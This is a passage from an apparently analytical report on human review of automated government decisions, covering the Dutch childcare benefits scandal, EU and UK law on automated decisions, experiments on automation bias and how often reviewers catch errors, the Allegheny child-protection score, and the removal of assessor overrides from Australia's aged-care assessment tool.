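The review in step 2 gave officials almost none of what a reviewer needs. An official who did not know why a score was high could not tell a suspicious application from an ordinary one that the model had misjudged, and could not explain the problem to the parent. The review also came after the money had stopped, so even a careful official could end the harm but not prevent it.

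Showing officials the reasons for each selection might have exposed the use of nationality much earlier, because they would have seen it listed as a factor in their cases. The Dutch government replied to Amnesty International that the data protection regulator had not found that, after the model selected people, officials stopped their benefits because of nationality. Amnesty answered that the discrimination lay in the selection. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a review, and a fair-minded reviewer could not undo that.

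Better information for reviewers would have fixed only part of the scandal. The tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave officials an incentive to find fraud. The law was also harsh. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), people lost a whole allowance over errors as small as a typo in a child's date of birth. The Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that lawmakers had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes and that the courts had failed to protect people. A well-informed reviewer could have cleared parents who had made no mistake, but could have done little for those who had made a small one.

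The number of victims is still disputed. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward. Citing an investigation by the newspaper NRC, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that, despite warnings from officials, the finance ministry paid compensation of €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims.

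### When European law counts a human as involved

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under European regulators' guidelines, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by adding an official who approves everything, because a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

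In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA produced the score and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the outcome for the applicant depended mainly on it. According to a summary in a document from the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, this applies even if a human makes the final decision.

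The judgment means that Article 22 may cover a score used by a government agency if officials almost always follow it, even if they sign the decisions themselves. A high rate of agreement does not prove that officials are failing to check the scores, since the software may be accurate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the number of overrides as a starting point for investigation. Planting errors in the scores would help to show whether reviewers agree because the software is accurate or because they are not checking it.

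*Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), advice from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens to the minister responsible for taxes, explains how Article 22 applies to government risk scoring. It interprets "decision" broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for a person, so the main issue is usually how serious those consequences are. An ordinary check of a tax return does not normally affect someone significantly, even if it takes extra time. Storing a risk label or sharing it with other agencies easily does, and the government needs a specific law to do either automatically.

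The regulator also specifies that a meaningful review must come after the software's decision but before its consequences, and that the official must understand how the software shaped the result. The childcare benefits review would fail both requirements, because the payments stopped before the review and the officials could not see the reasons for the decision.

This approach lets an agency use software to choose whom to check, as long as a person then decides what happens. One weakness is that many small burdens can fall on the same people. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, recognises this in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which asked the tax authority to examine its selection tools. It gives the example of chronically ill people on low incomes who claim large medical deductions. One check may be a minor nuisance, but being selected year after year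 could affect them significantly.

The same document shows that the tax authority knew little about its own reviews. It was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent, and it did not know whether a few of them had any. The regulator told it to find out whether the reported interventions were meaningful. The tax authority had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10 per cent of the tools and had not used the Dutch rights assessment for any. Some of the tools without human involvement may be lawful, because Article 22 does not require a reviewer where the consequences are minor.

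The regulator published its final guidance on meaningful intervention in July 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the guidance as practical help built around examples and questions. The guidance sets no minimum review time or override rate, and a single minimum would be hard to justify for decisions as different as a parking permit and a fraud accusation. But an agency can answer every question in the guidance and still not know whether its reviewers catch errors.

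Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover systems that only advise an official, which the GDPR's Article 22 may not. But they do not apply to most government uses until December 2027, and they do not give applicants the right to have a person reconsider a decision.

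### Britain and the duty to inquire

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the new Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in making it.

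The safeguards don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the result. Suppose the rent-allowance city were in Britain. If its software refused the flatmates automatically, they would have the right to ask for a person to intervene. If a caseworker read the file, considered the software's recommendation and accepted it, Article 22C would not protect them. This makes some sense, since a person has already looked at the case. But the caseworker may have trusted a program that nobody had tested on shared flats, and a second review by someone who trusted it just as much would not help much.

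*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an older rule of English public law can fill this gap. The rule comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but after an election the new councillors decided to keep them. They had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary ordered the council to follow the original plan, saying that keeping the grammar schools was unreasonable.

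The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the order in 1976. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them, so he had not informed himself properly. Lawyers call the obligation to do so the *Tameside* duty.

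Huq would apply the duty to the software as well as to the facts of the case. An authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. How much it must find out would depend on the legislation and how far officials rely on the system. To defend its refusal, the city would need a reasonable basis for trusting the recommendation, such as tests that included shared flats, and not just proof that a caseworker had read the file.

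The main difficulty is that courts leave public authorities a lot of freedom. In a later case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court said that the authority mainly decides what to investigate. A judge steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. A city that had run a few poor tests might therefore win, even if a better test would have exposed the error.

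The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about reliability becomes central to a decision once officials depend heavily on the software. Huq's argument is convincing where an agency has done no testing. Craig's approach would work better where the agency has tested badly, since a judge could examine the quality of the tests.

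Even a successful *Tameside* claim would not give the flatmates everything that Article 22C offers. They would have to go to court after the refusal, and the usual remedy is an order to make the decision again. The city could then test its software properly and either find the error and grant the allowance, or refuse again on better evidence. The flatmates would also have to know that software had recommended the refusal, or they would have no reason to ask what the city knew about the software's reliability.

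## How often reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can have the time, information and authority that the law requires and still approve a wrong decision. Governments have usually written their rules on human oversight without measurements of how often this happens. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 23 are laws or bills and eight are official guidance. The other ten are manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection.

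### What the policies assume

Green sorts the policies by what they ask of the human.

| Approach | Policies | What it asks for | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | A human role in the decision, or rights for people who face a fully automated one | A token human role is enough to escape the rule |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | An official who is free to depart from the output | Officials tend to depart from it in the wrong cases |
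| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | An official who can disagree, understands the system and weighs other information | No policy defines "meaningful", and the evidence that these conditions help is poor |

Twelve of the laws and bills that restrict solely automated decisions let a person ask for human intervention after the decision. By then the person may have lost money, and they may not know they can ask.

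Green finds two flaws in the policies as a whole. One is that they rely on people to catch errors, which most research suggests people can't do. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its wrong predictions, which is harder than making a prediction unaided. London police using live facial recognition, for example, believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were.

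The other flaw of human review is that it makes a bad system look safe and puts the blame on the reviewer when the system fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Courts have relied on human discretion too. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score serves no purpose unless it can change a sentence, and then it needs to be good enough to justify that influence.

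The argument that review is harder than prediction is strongest where the software outperforms staff. Under Robodebt it did worse, because averaging produced wrong answers where officers working by hand got the right ones. The argument also applies less to mistakes about present facts. A caseworker can find out today whether two tenants are a couple, but cannot know whether a defendant will miss a court date next month. Green accepts that better training and design could improve review, and treats the possible gain as an open research question.

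### Experiments with risk scores

Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept bad advice from software, and algorithm aversion can lead them to reject good advice. With automation bias, a reviewer may act on a false alarm or miss a problem because the software raised no alarm.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) summarises two often-cited experiments that Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran in 2019. In one, people estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Some saw an algorithm's estimate first, some gave their own estimate both before and after seeing it, and some never saw it. The people who gave estimates both before and after were the most accurate.

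The other experiment varied the defendant's race. Participants added their own racial bias by following the algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

Green also concludes from this work that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate on average, but that their decisions about when to depart from it are typically wrong. Green helped carry out the research and so is not an independent judge of it, but data from real courts are consistent with this conclusion. Judges in several parts of the United States have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges may have good reasons for some overrides that the score leaves out, but the racial gap is much harder to justify.

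Larger errors are not necessarily easier to catch. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American teenagers had done in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles, each with nine facts such as the teenager's favourite subject and family background. They also got a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. Participants knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average.

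Of the 292 participants, 184 could adjust the recommendation before submitting it, and their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They changed recommendations with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than those with small errors. They also followed the model more closely than they followed the other person, although the two sources gave almost identical answers.

Participants saw the same nine facts the model had used, and nobody told them during the experiment whether their answers were right. A teenager whose result was far from the model's prediction probably looked like any other teenager on the screen. The experiment is therefore a fair test of a reviewer who has only the model's inputs, but a poor test of a caseworker who can call someone for more information.

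People who could adjust the answer nevertheless felt more confident in it, at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 among people who had to submit the recommendation unchanged. They were also more willing to choose the algorithm as their adviser. This supports Green's warning about false security, because being able to intervene made people more comfortable with the system without improving the results.

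### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, software that predicts which prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. They cite a finding that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The comparison suggests that officials miss errors, but it is loose because the 3.2 per cent covers prisoners at every risk level, and most of the low-risk ratings may be correct.

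Officials who use such software usually see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. The researchers tested whether reversing this order helps. They recruited 150 people in Spain through an online platform and gave each of them three criminal cases whose witness statements clearly pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

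One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a separate judgement. The other group gave their judgement before they saw the rating. The table shows how many people reached the right answer in the case where the AI was wrong.

| Task | AI's rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Giving their own judgement | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

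People who judged the case before seeing the AI's incorrect rating did far better at first. But many who had reached the right answer alone gave it up after seeing the rating, and most of the advantage disappeared. The remaining gap, between 34.2 and 43.2 per cent, was not statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 ended up agreeing with the machine's wrong rating, while 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 chose "medium", the only option left. In a benefits office, hedging like this could be harmless if it meant asking the applicant for another document, but it would be harmful if it meant paying half the allowance.

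A larger experiment gave 260 Spanish speakers from several countries nine cases, three of them with wrong AI ratings. Participants estimated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100, one group before seeing the AI's rating and the other after. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average estimate was 18 in the group that judged first and 28 in the group that saw the rating first. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. When participants confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, only about 30 per cent of each group got all three wrongly rated cases right.

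These results qualify the advice to have reviewers record their own view before they see the output. The record still shows any disagreement, but the same reviewer may not be the best person to settle it. Agudo and colleagues suggest having another person or a committee decide when the human and the machine disagree. This would cost much less than giving every case a second reviewer, if disagreements were fairly rare.

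The participants were members of the public, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers. The AI was also wrong in a third of the cases. Systems in actual use usually make fewer errors, so their reviewers get fewer reminders to stay alert.

### Advice that favours one group

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias among people assessing teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

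A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. The two researchers call this tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence." Whether the advice came from software or a person made no significant difference. The pattern did not recur in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants. That experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually wary of discrimination.

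Officials also accept recommendations selectively when no stereotype is involved. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers like these might reject a foolish recommendation, but they would also reject a sound one that corrected a prejudice.

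The largest of these experiments with working professionals is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission study of hiring and lending that the EDPS cites in its guidance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock, to simulate a job, or decided how much borrowed money to return, to simulate a loan.

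About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
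| Fair system | No gender bias remained | Bias remained |
| Generic system | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Yet the generic system's weak influence was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. An agency that sees its staff often override the software might conclude that they are thinking for themselves, even though the software is still shifting the results for a whole group.

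The experiment's payment rules may have encouraged this. Participants earned more when their chosen applicant performed well, and most would have earned more by following either system exactly, so the rules rewarded them for accepting discriminatory advice. Real employers and agencies also set targets. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

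The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight cannot prevent discrimination by itself and may even perpetuate it. That is right for this setting. Elsewhere, whether adding a person makes the result fairer will depend partly on which group the person and the software each favour, and adding one will not help if both favour the same group.

### A fault in a child protection score

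Experiments cannot reproduce the pressure of deciding whether a child is in danger. The best evidence from a working government system comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the report for investigation. Since August 2016, call workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using government records about the family.

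The score combines two predictions for each child, the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home and the chance of another report to the hotline. The screen shows the highest result for any child in the case. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, but the worker can still close the case if a supervisor agrees.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the score could leave out parts of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. The study covered 11,802 reports up to the end of 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

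The workers did pay attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they sent for investigation 58 per cent of the cases that it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they sent 71 per cent. This changed which families investigators visited, but the overall share of cases sent for investigation stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county had a fixed number of investigators.

The workers did not follow it blindly either.

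| Reports | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory on screen | 66% |
| Those labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other reports shown a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

The last two rows are the most impressive because the displayed scores were in the same range for both groups, but workers were about twice as likely to investigate the families whose true score was higher. Among cases that should have had a mandatory label, the investigation rate hardly changed with the displayed score, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

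Investigators' decisions suggest that the workers chose well. Of the families in the 11 to 15 range who got a visit, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others. This second test is useful because it does not use the tool's own prediction as the right answer.

The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They overruled 34 per cent of all mandatory labels and 43 per cent of the mistaken ones, so 57 per cent of the families with mistaken labels still faced an investigation. They also overruled some correct labels, but fewer than 34 per cent of them. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparable pattern of correction where the tool had overstated the risk.

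Call workers may reasonably fear missing an abused child more than troubling a family without cause. By contrast, a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that when people had miscalculated recommended sentences, judges in Maryland tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. An agency therefore needs to know which kind of error its reviewers catch, because an average catch rate could hide a group of people whom review does not protect.

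After the tool launched, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Workers did not seem more willing to follow its advice for one group than for the other, or for families in poorer neighbourhoods. This before-and-after comparison does not show what the tool would have done on its own.

The study is also limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so it contains fewer serious errors than the number of reports might suggest. The researchers also could not change the office's features one at a time to see which mattered. Their explanation for the workers' success is still persuasive. The workers had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still showed the history missing from the score. They had also done the job for years without a score, so they knew how to read those records.

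### Why the results differ

The students in Zurich and the call workers in Pennsylvania are the two extremes in the evidence, and they differed most clearly in the information they had. Students who doubted the model could only reread the nine facts it had used, while call workers who doubted the score had a second source. By this standard, the rent-allowance caseworker is well placed to catch the flatmate error if the job includes phoning the applicant. Even a conscientious caseworker is in the same position as the students if they see only the household's total income and a recommended refusal.

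The kind of question also affects how reviewers err. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly dealt with tasks where someone could find the right answer at the time, such as spotting a fault in an aircraft or diagnosing a patient. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly dealt with predictions about what people will do. When a prediction proves wrong, people lose faith in the software, even if it is more accurate than they are. An agency should expect some over-reliance when software checks documents, and some unjustified overrides when it predicts fraud.

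On tasks with a right answer, trusting software too much can greatly increase errors. Agudo and colleagues describe a prescribing experiment in which software wrongly warned that a drug did not suit a patient, and prescribing errors rose by 56.9 per cent.

Researchers also disagree about whether members of the public can stand in for officials. Agudo and colleagues defend their choice of participants by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. More recent evidence suggests that background can make a large difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, while cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Cadets are not caseworkers, but the gap suggests that an error rate from one group may not apply to another.

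Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were better at resisting bad advice, but they did not seem any readier to take good advice. The earlier model assumed that reviewers spoil only 2 per cent of correct decisions. Because most advice from a decent system is correct, a higher rate could easily cancel out the benefit of the errors they fix.

An office may also lose experience as staff leave. The Allegheny workers learned to assess reports before the tool existed, but their successors will see a score beside every case from their first day. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether new workers would catch as many errors, and suggest that they may need training in using the underlying records. An agency could give new staff a few months of cases without the software, which would be somewhat less efficient but would teach them what an ordinary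 file looks like.

Workload and accountability affect reviewers whatever their background. Studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues link complex tasks and time pressure to over-reliance on software. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information. This helps only if the agency holds them accountable for accuracy. The Polish employment advisers had to answer for correcting the software, which gave them a reason to leave its mistakes alone.

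Warnings seem to be a weaker remedy, and a general warning doesn't identify which cases are wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a message about possible AI mistakes made people less likely to absorb the system's bias, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. The bankers and recruiters in the Commission's experiment also received a warning, yet the generic system still shifted their choices.

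Studies disagree partly because they define errors differently. Agudo and colleagues could count mistakes because they wrote cases with an obvious right verdict. Many official decisions have no obvious right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the company that makes the software and the organisation that uses it may have different ideas of fairness. If nobody can say what the unbiased result would have been, it is hard to prove that automation bias changed it. The paper suggests that expert testimony is probably the only workable proof in a legal dispute for now. An agency can avoid part of this problem by testing its reviewers on clear factual errors, but the results may be a poor guide to how they handle contested judgements.

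Most of these findings date from before 2025 and concern older systems that gave the reviewer a score, a grade or a yes-or-no recommendation. Published experiments in which officials review a language model's work are still scarce. The older results may be too optimistic for language models, which can summarise the file and write reasons for their recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered a simpler version of this problem in Allegheny County, where the tool showed workers only a score. A list of the inputs might have helped workers discover the fault, but it might also have led them to think they didn't need to open the original records. If the screen had shown a fluent paragraph stating that a family had no history with the county, fewer workers might have opened the records that showed otherwise.

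## A removed override: Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Like the call workers in Allegheny County, Australia's aged-care assessors have information the software lacks, because they interview the older person, sometimes in the person's home. But since 1 November 2025 they have had to accept the level of continuing home support the software assigns, even when they think it is wrong.

### How the tool sets a care level

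The Integrated Assessment Tool is a digital questionnaire that replaced an older form on 1 July 2024. Since November 2025 it has determined what people receive from Support at Home, a federal programme that subsidises care for older people in their own homes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of papers released under freedom of information law, explains most of the process:

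1. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers. The department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) lets assessors use a web portal, an app or a paper copy that they type up later.
2. If the answers call for it, the assessor adds one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, such as scales for mobility, memory or depression.
3. An algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. It considers what the person can do, then how far someone is already meeting their needs, and then "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others like it.
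4. A separate algorithm puts the person in a priority category for Support at Home.
5. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves the services and the level.

The Aged Care Rules, which the government makes under the Aged Care Act 2024, contain the criteria for the first two layers of the funding algorithm. They leave out the third layer, a set of regression equations fitted to data from past assessments, so a reader cannot work out every result from the rules alone.

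The tool is formally decision support, since a delegate makes each decision, but in practice the algorithm decides because the delegate cannot choose a level other than the algorithm's.

### How the override disappeared

When the department tested the questionnaire in 2023, it had not decided how much responsibility a human would keep for funding decisions. Assessors later heard that they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, according to the trade news site HelloCare (2026). Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant in the working group that helped design the tool, said the launched version was a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

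The released papers cover the last few weeks before the launch. On 14 October 2025 a senior official circulated a summary of the law, under which delegates choose the level but must follow the criteria and methods in the rules. Officials were still discussing example cases the following weekend. On the Sunday evening, less than two weeks before the launch, one wrote that some draft instructions ran into "the authority issue".

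The department prepared a notice for assessment organisations dated 31 October, the day before the launch. It explained that a new edition of the assessment manual "clarified" when assessors could override the tool. They could still override it to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, but they could not change someone's level of continuing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

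Officials also had talking points for phoning the organisations that day. These described the override as "now limited", which describes the change more accurately than "clarified". One expected question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people, and the answer was no. The override button stayed in the software, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

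The talking points give a legal reason for the change. Rule 81-10 sets criteria for each level, and the department read it as forbidding any other continuing level. Senator Paul Scarr, who sat on the committee that checks such rules, told the Senate in March 2026 that rule 81-10 did not mention overrides and that the committee had no hint that guidance would prohibit them (Scarr 2026, *Senate Speech*). Both accounts can be true, because a rule can leave no room for discretion without mentioning it.

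The legal reading explains why the department could not restore the override through its manual, but not why the government made rules without one. The department blacked out the legal advice and much of the internal discussion, so it is unclear whether anyone intended this result or officials noticed it only in October. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, cites released emails as showing that the department warned Sam Rae, the aged care minister, three days before the launch. If so, Rae could still have delayed the change.

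The department removed the override without consulting providers or consumer advocates, according to Senate hearing evidence reported by Aged Care Guide. Those groups might well have asked what an assessor should do when the tool's result was plainly wrong.

### What was left of the checkpoint

Most of the checkpoint survived the change, which makes the loss easy to miss from outside.

| Property | What remained for continuing home support | What was missing |
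|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every assessment | Nothing |
| Who acts | An assessor and a delegate | Consistent training for assessors |
| What they see | The person, the answers and the result | The equations in the third layer; sometimes clinical information |
| What they may do | Correct a mistaken answer | The power to set a different level |
| What record remains | The answers and the result | A reliable record of disagreement |

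Assessors' loss of the power to override results matters most, but it also makes the harm harder to discover. The software asks for a reason when an assessor overrides a result, but an assessor who accepts a level they believe is wrong may leave no record of that belief. The department promised to monitor the algorithm's results, but by restricting overrides it lost much of the evidence that would have helped. Frequent overrides in one kind of case would have been an obvious warning sign.

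Being able to correct answers is a poor substitute for an override. It helps if someone ticked the wrong box, but not if every answer is right and the formula gives them too little weight. It could also tempt an assessor to exaggerate an answer to reach a fairer level. An exaggerated answer is harder to detect than an open override and would distort the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

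### Effects on applicants

The tool has no published error rate, so most of the evidence comes from people with a reason to complain. The best figures are for formal reviews, which people can request within 28 days of the decision notice. Aged Care Guide reported that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions they ruled on. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so the rate for all applicants is probably much lower. Still, 59 per cent is too high to dismiss the complaints as mere disappointment. Reviewers bound by rule 81-10 presumably change a funding level by correcting the answers behind it. If so, the figure excludes any errors in the formula.

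Adrian Morgan, general manager of the Queensland provider Flexi Care, wrote that 37 per cent of its requests to raise a client's level were failing, up from virtually none before November 2025, as The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported. This is one company's count, and the loss of the override may account for only part of the increase because the whole programme changed on the same day. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers know their clients well, but they also earn more when a client has a higher level.

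The petition's author describes a partner with a brain tumour who needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner moved from level 3 of 4 under the old programme to level 3 of 8 under the new one, with a fraction of the support. The author expects the physiotherapy to stop because a pension of A$900 a fortnight cannot cover the gap.

The priority algorithm has drawn separate complaints. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) describes a man who had a low priority rating before he died. His case shows why an assessor might want to change the priority as well as the level, though it cannot establish that a higher rating would have helped him.

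Waiting times are weak evidence against the tool, because the queues were already long. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. The petition cites a television investigation that found more than 4,800 people had died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had agreed they needed. Both figures predate the loss of the override.

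In July 2026 the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who oversees the aged-care system, listed flaws in the tool among several causes of people's decline, along with long waits, higher prices and the fees people pay towards their care (*Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry*, 2026). An override would not address prices, fees or a shortage of funded places.

### The case for a binding algorithm

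The department argues that funding is limited and that people with similar needs should get similar support, whoever assesses them. If one assessor routinely awards a level higher than another would, some people get extra care while others wait longer. The previous arrangements did have problems with equity, which the government's own advisory group, the Council of Elders, noted in its *Meeting Communique* (2026). The experiment in Switzerland also supports caution about overrides, because participants who could adjust a model's predictions made them worse.

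Aged-care assessors, however, meet the person they are assessing, so they are more like the Allegheny call workers, who did catch errors. Sympathy for that person might still push levels up over time. The department could watch for this by comparing assessors' override rates and checking a sample of their reasons for overriding.

The algorithm also guarantees less consistency than the department suggests. It gives the same level for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. The Council of Elders warned in February 2026 that uneven training was leading to different assessments and that assessors had limited access to clinical information. Without an override, even a well-trained assessor cannot correct the result when the questions miss something important.

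The department has blamed assessors' inputs for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had missed the point. Some results probably come from bad inputs, as the successful reviews suggest. But that doesn't justify treating the result as final; it is a reason to train assessors better and to let an experienced one intervene when a result makes no sense.

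As evidence that the algorithm is sound, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to revise the funding algorithm. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the 2023 data, which covered 22,002 assessments, and the department released that review with its other papers. Taylor Fry checked only whether the data were fit for purpose and did not examine the model built from them.

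Taylor Fry's opinion mainly covered a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. Its scope did not include whether the system could perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

The review also found little data on some conditions. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. This was probably because few of them met the criteria for those tests, and so may not be a fault in the trial. But it left a small sample for working out how much support people with these conditions need. Assessors also rarely used tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department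 reminded them to do so.

The later 200,000 assessments should have eased the problem of small numbers. They could also have served as a shadow run if the department had compared the algorithm's levels with those people chose. An opinion article in Aged Care Insite says no studies show how well the integrated assessments predict the services people receive or how they fare. It also argues that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. That can happen, but unrelated errors can also partly cancel out, and only a test against real cases would show which effect is larger.

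Officials told the Senate that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its rollout, according to Aged Care Guide. This is consistent with the 2023 exercise, which tested the questions and gathered data but did not test whether the finished algorithm gives people the right level.

### The Ombudsman's findings

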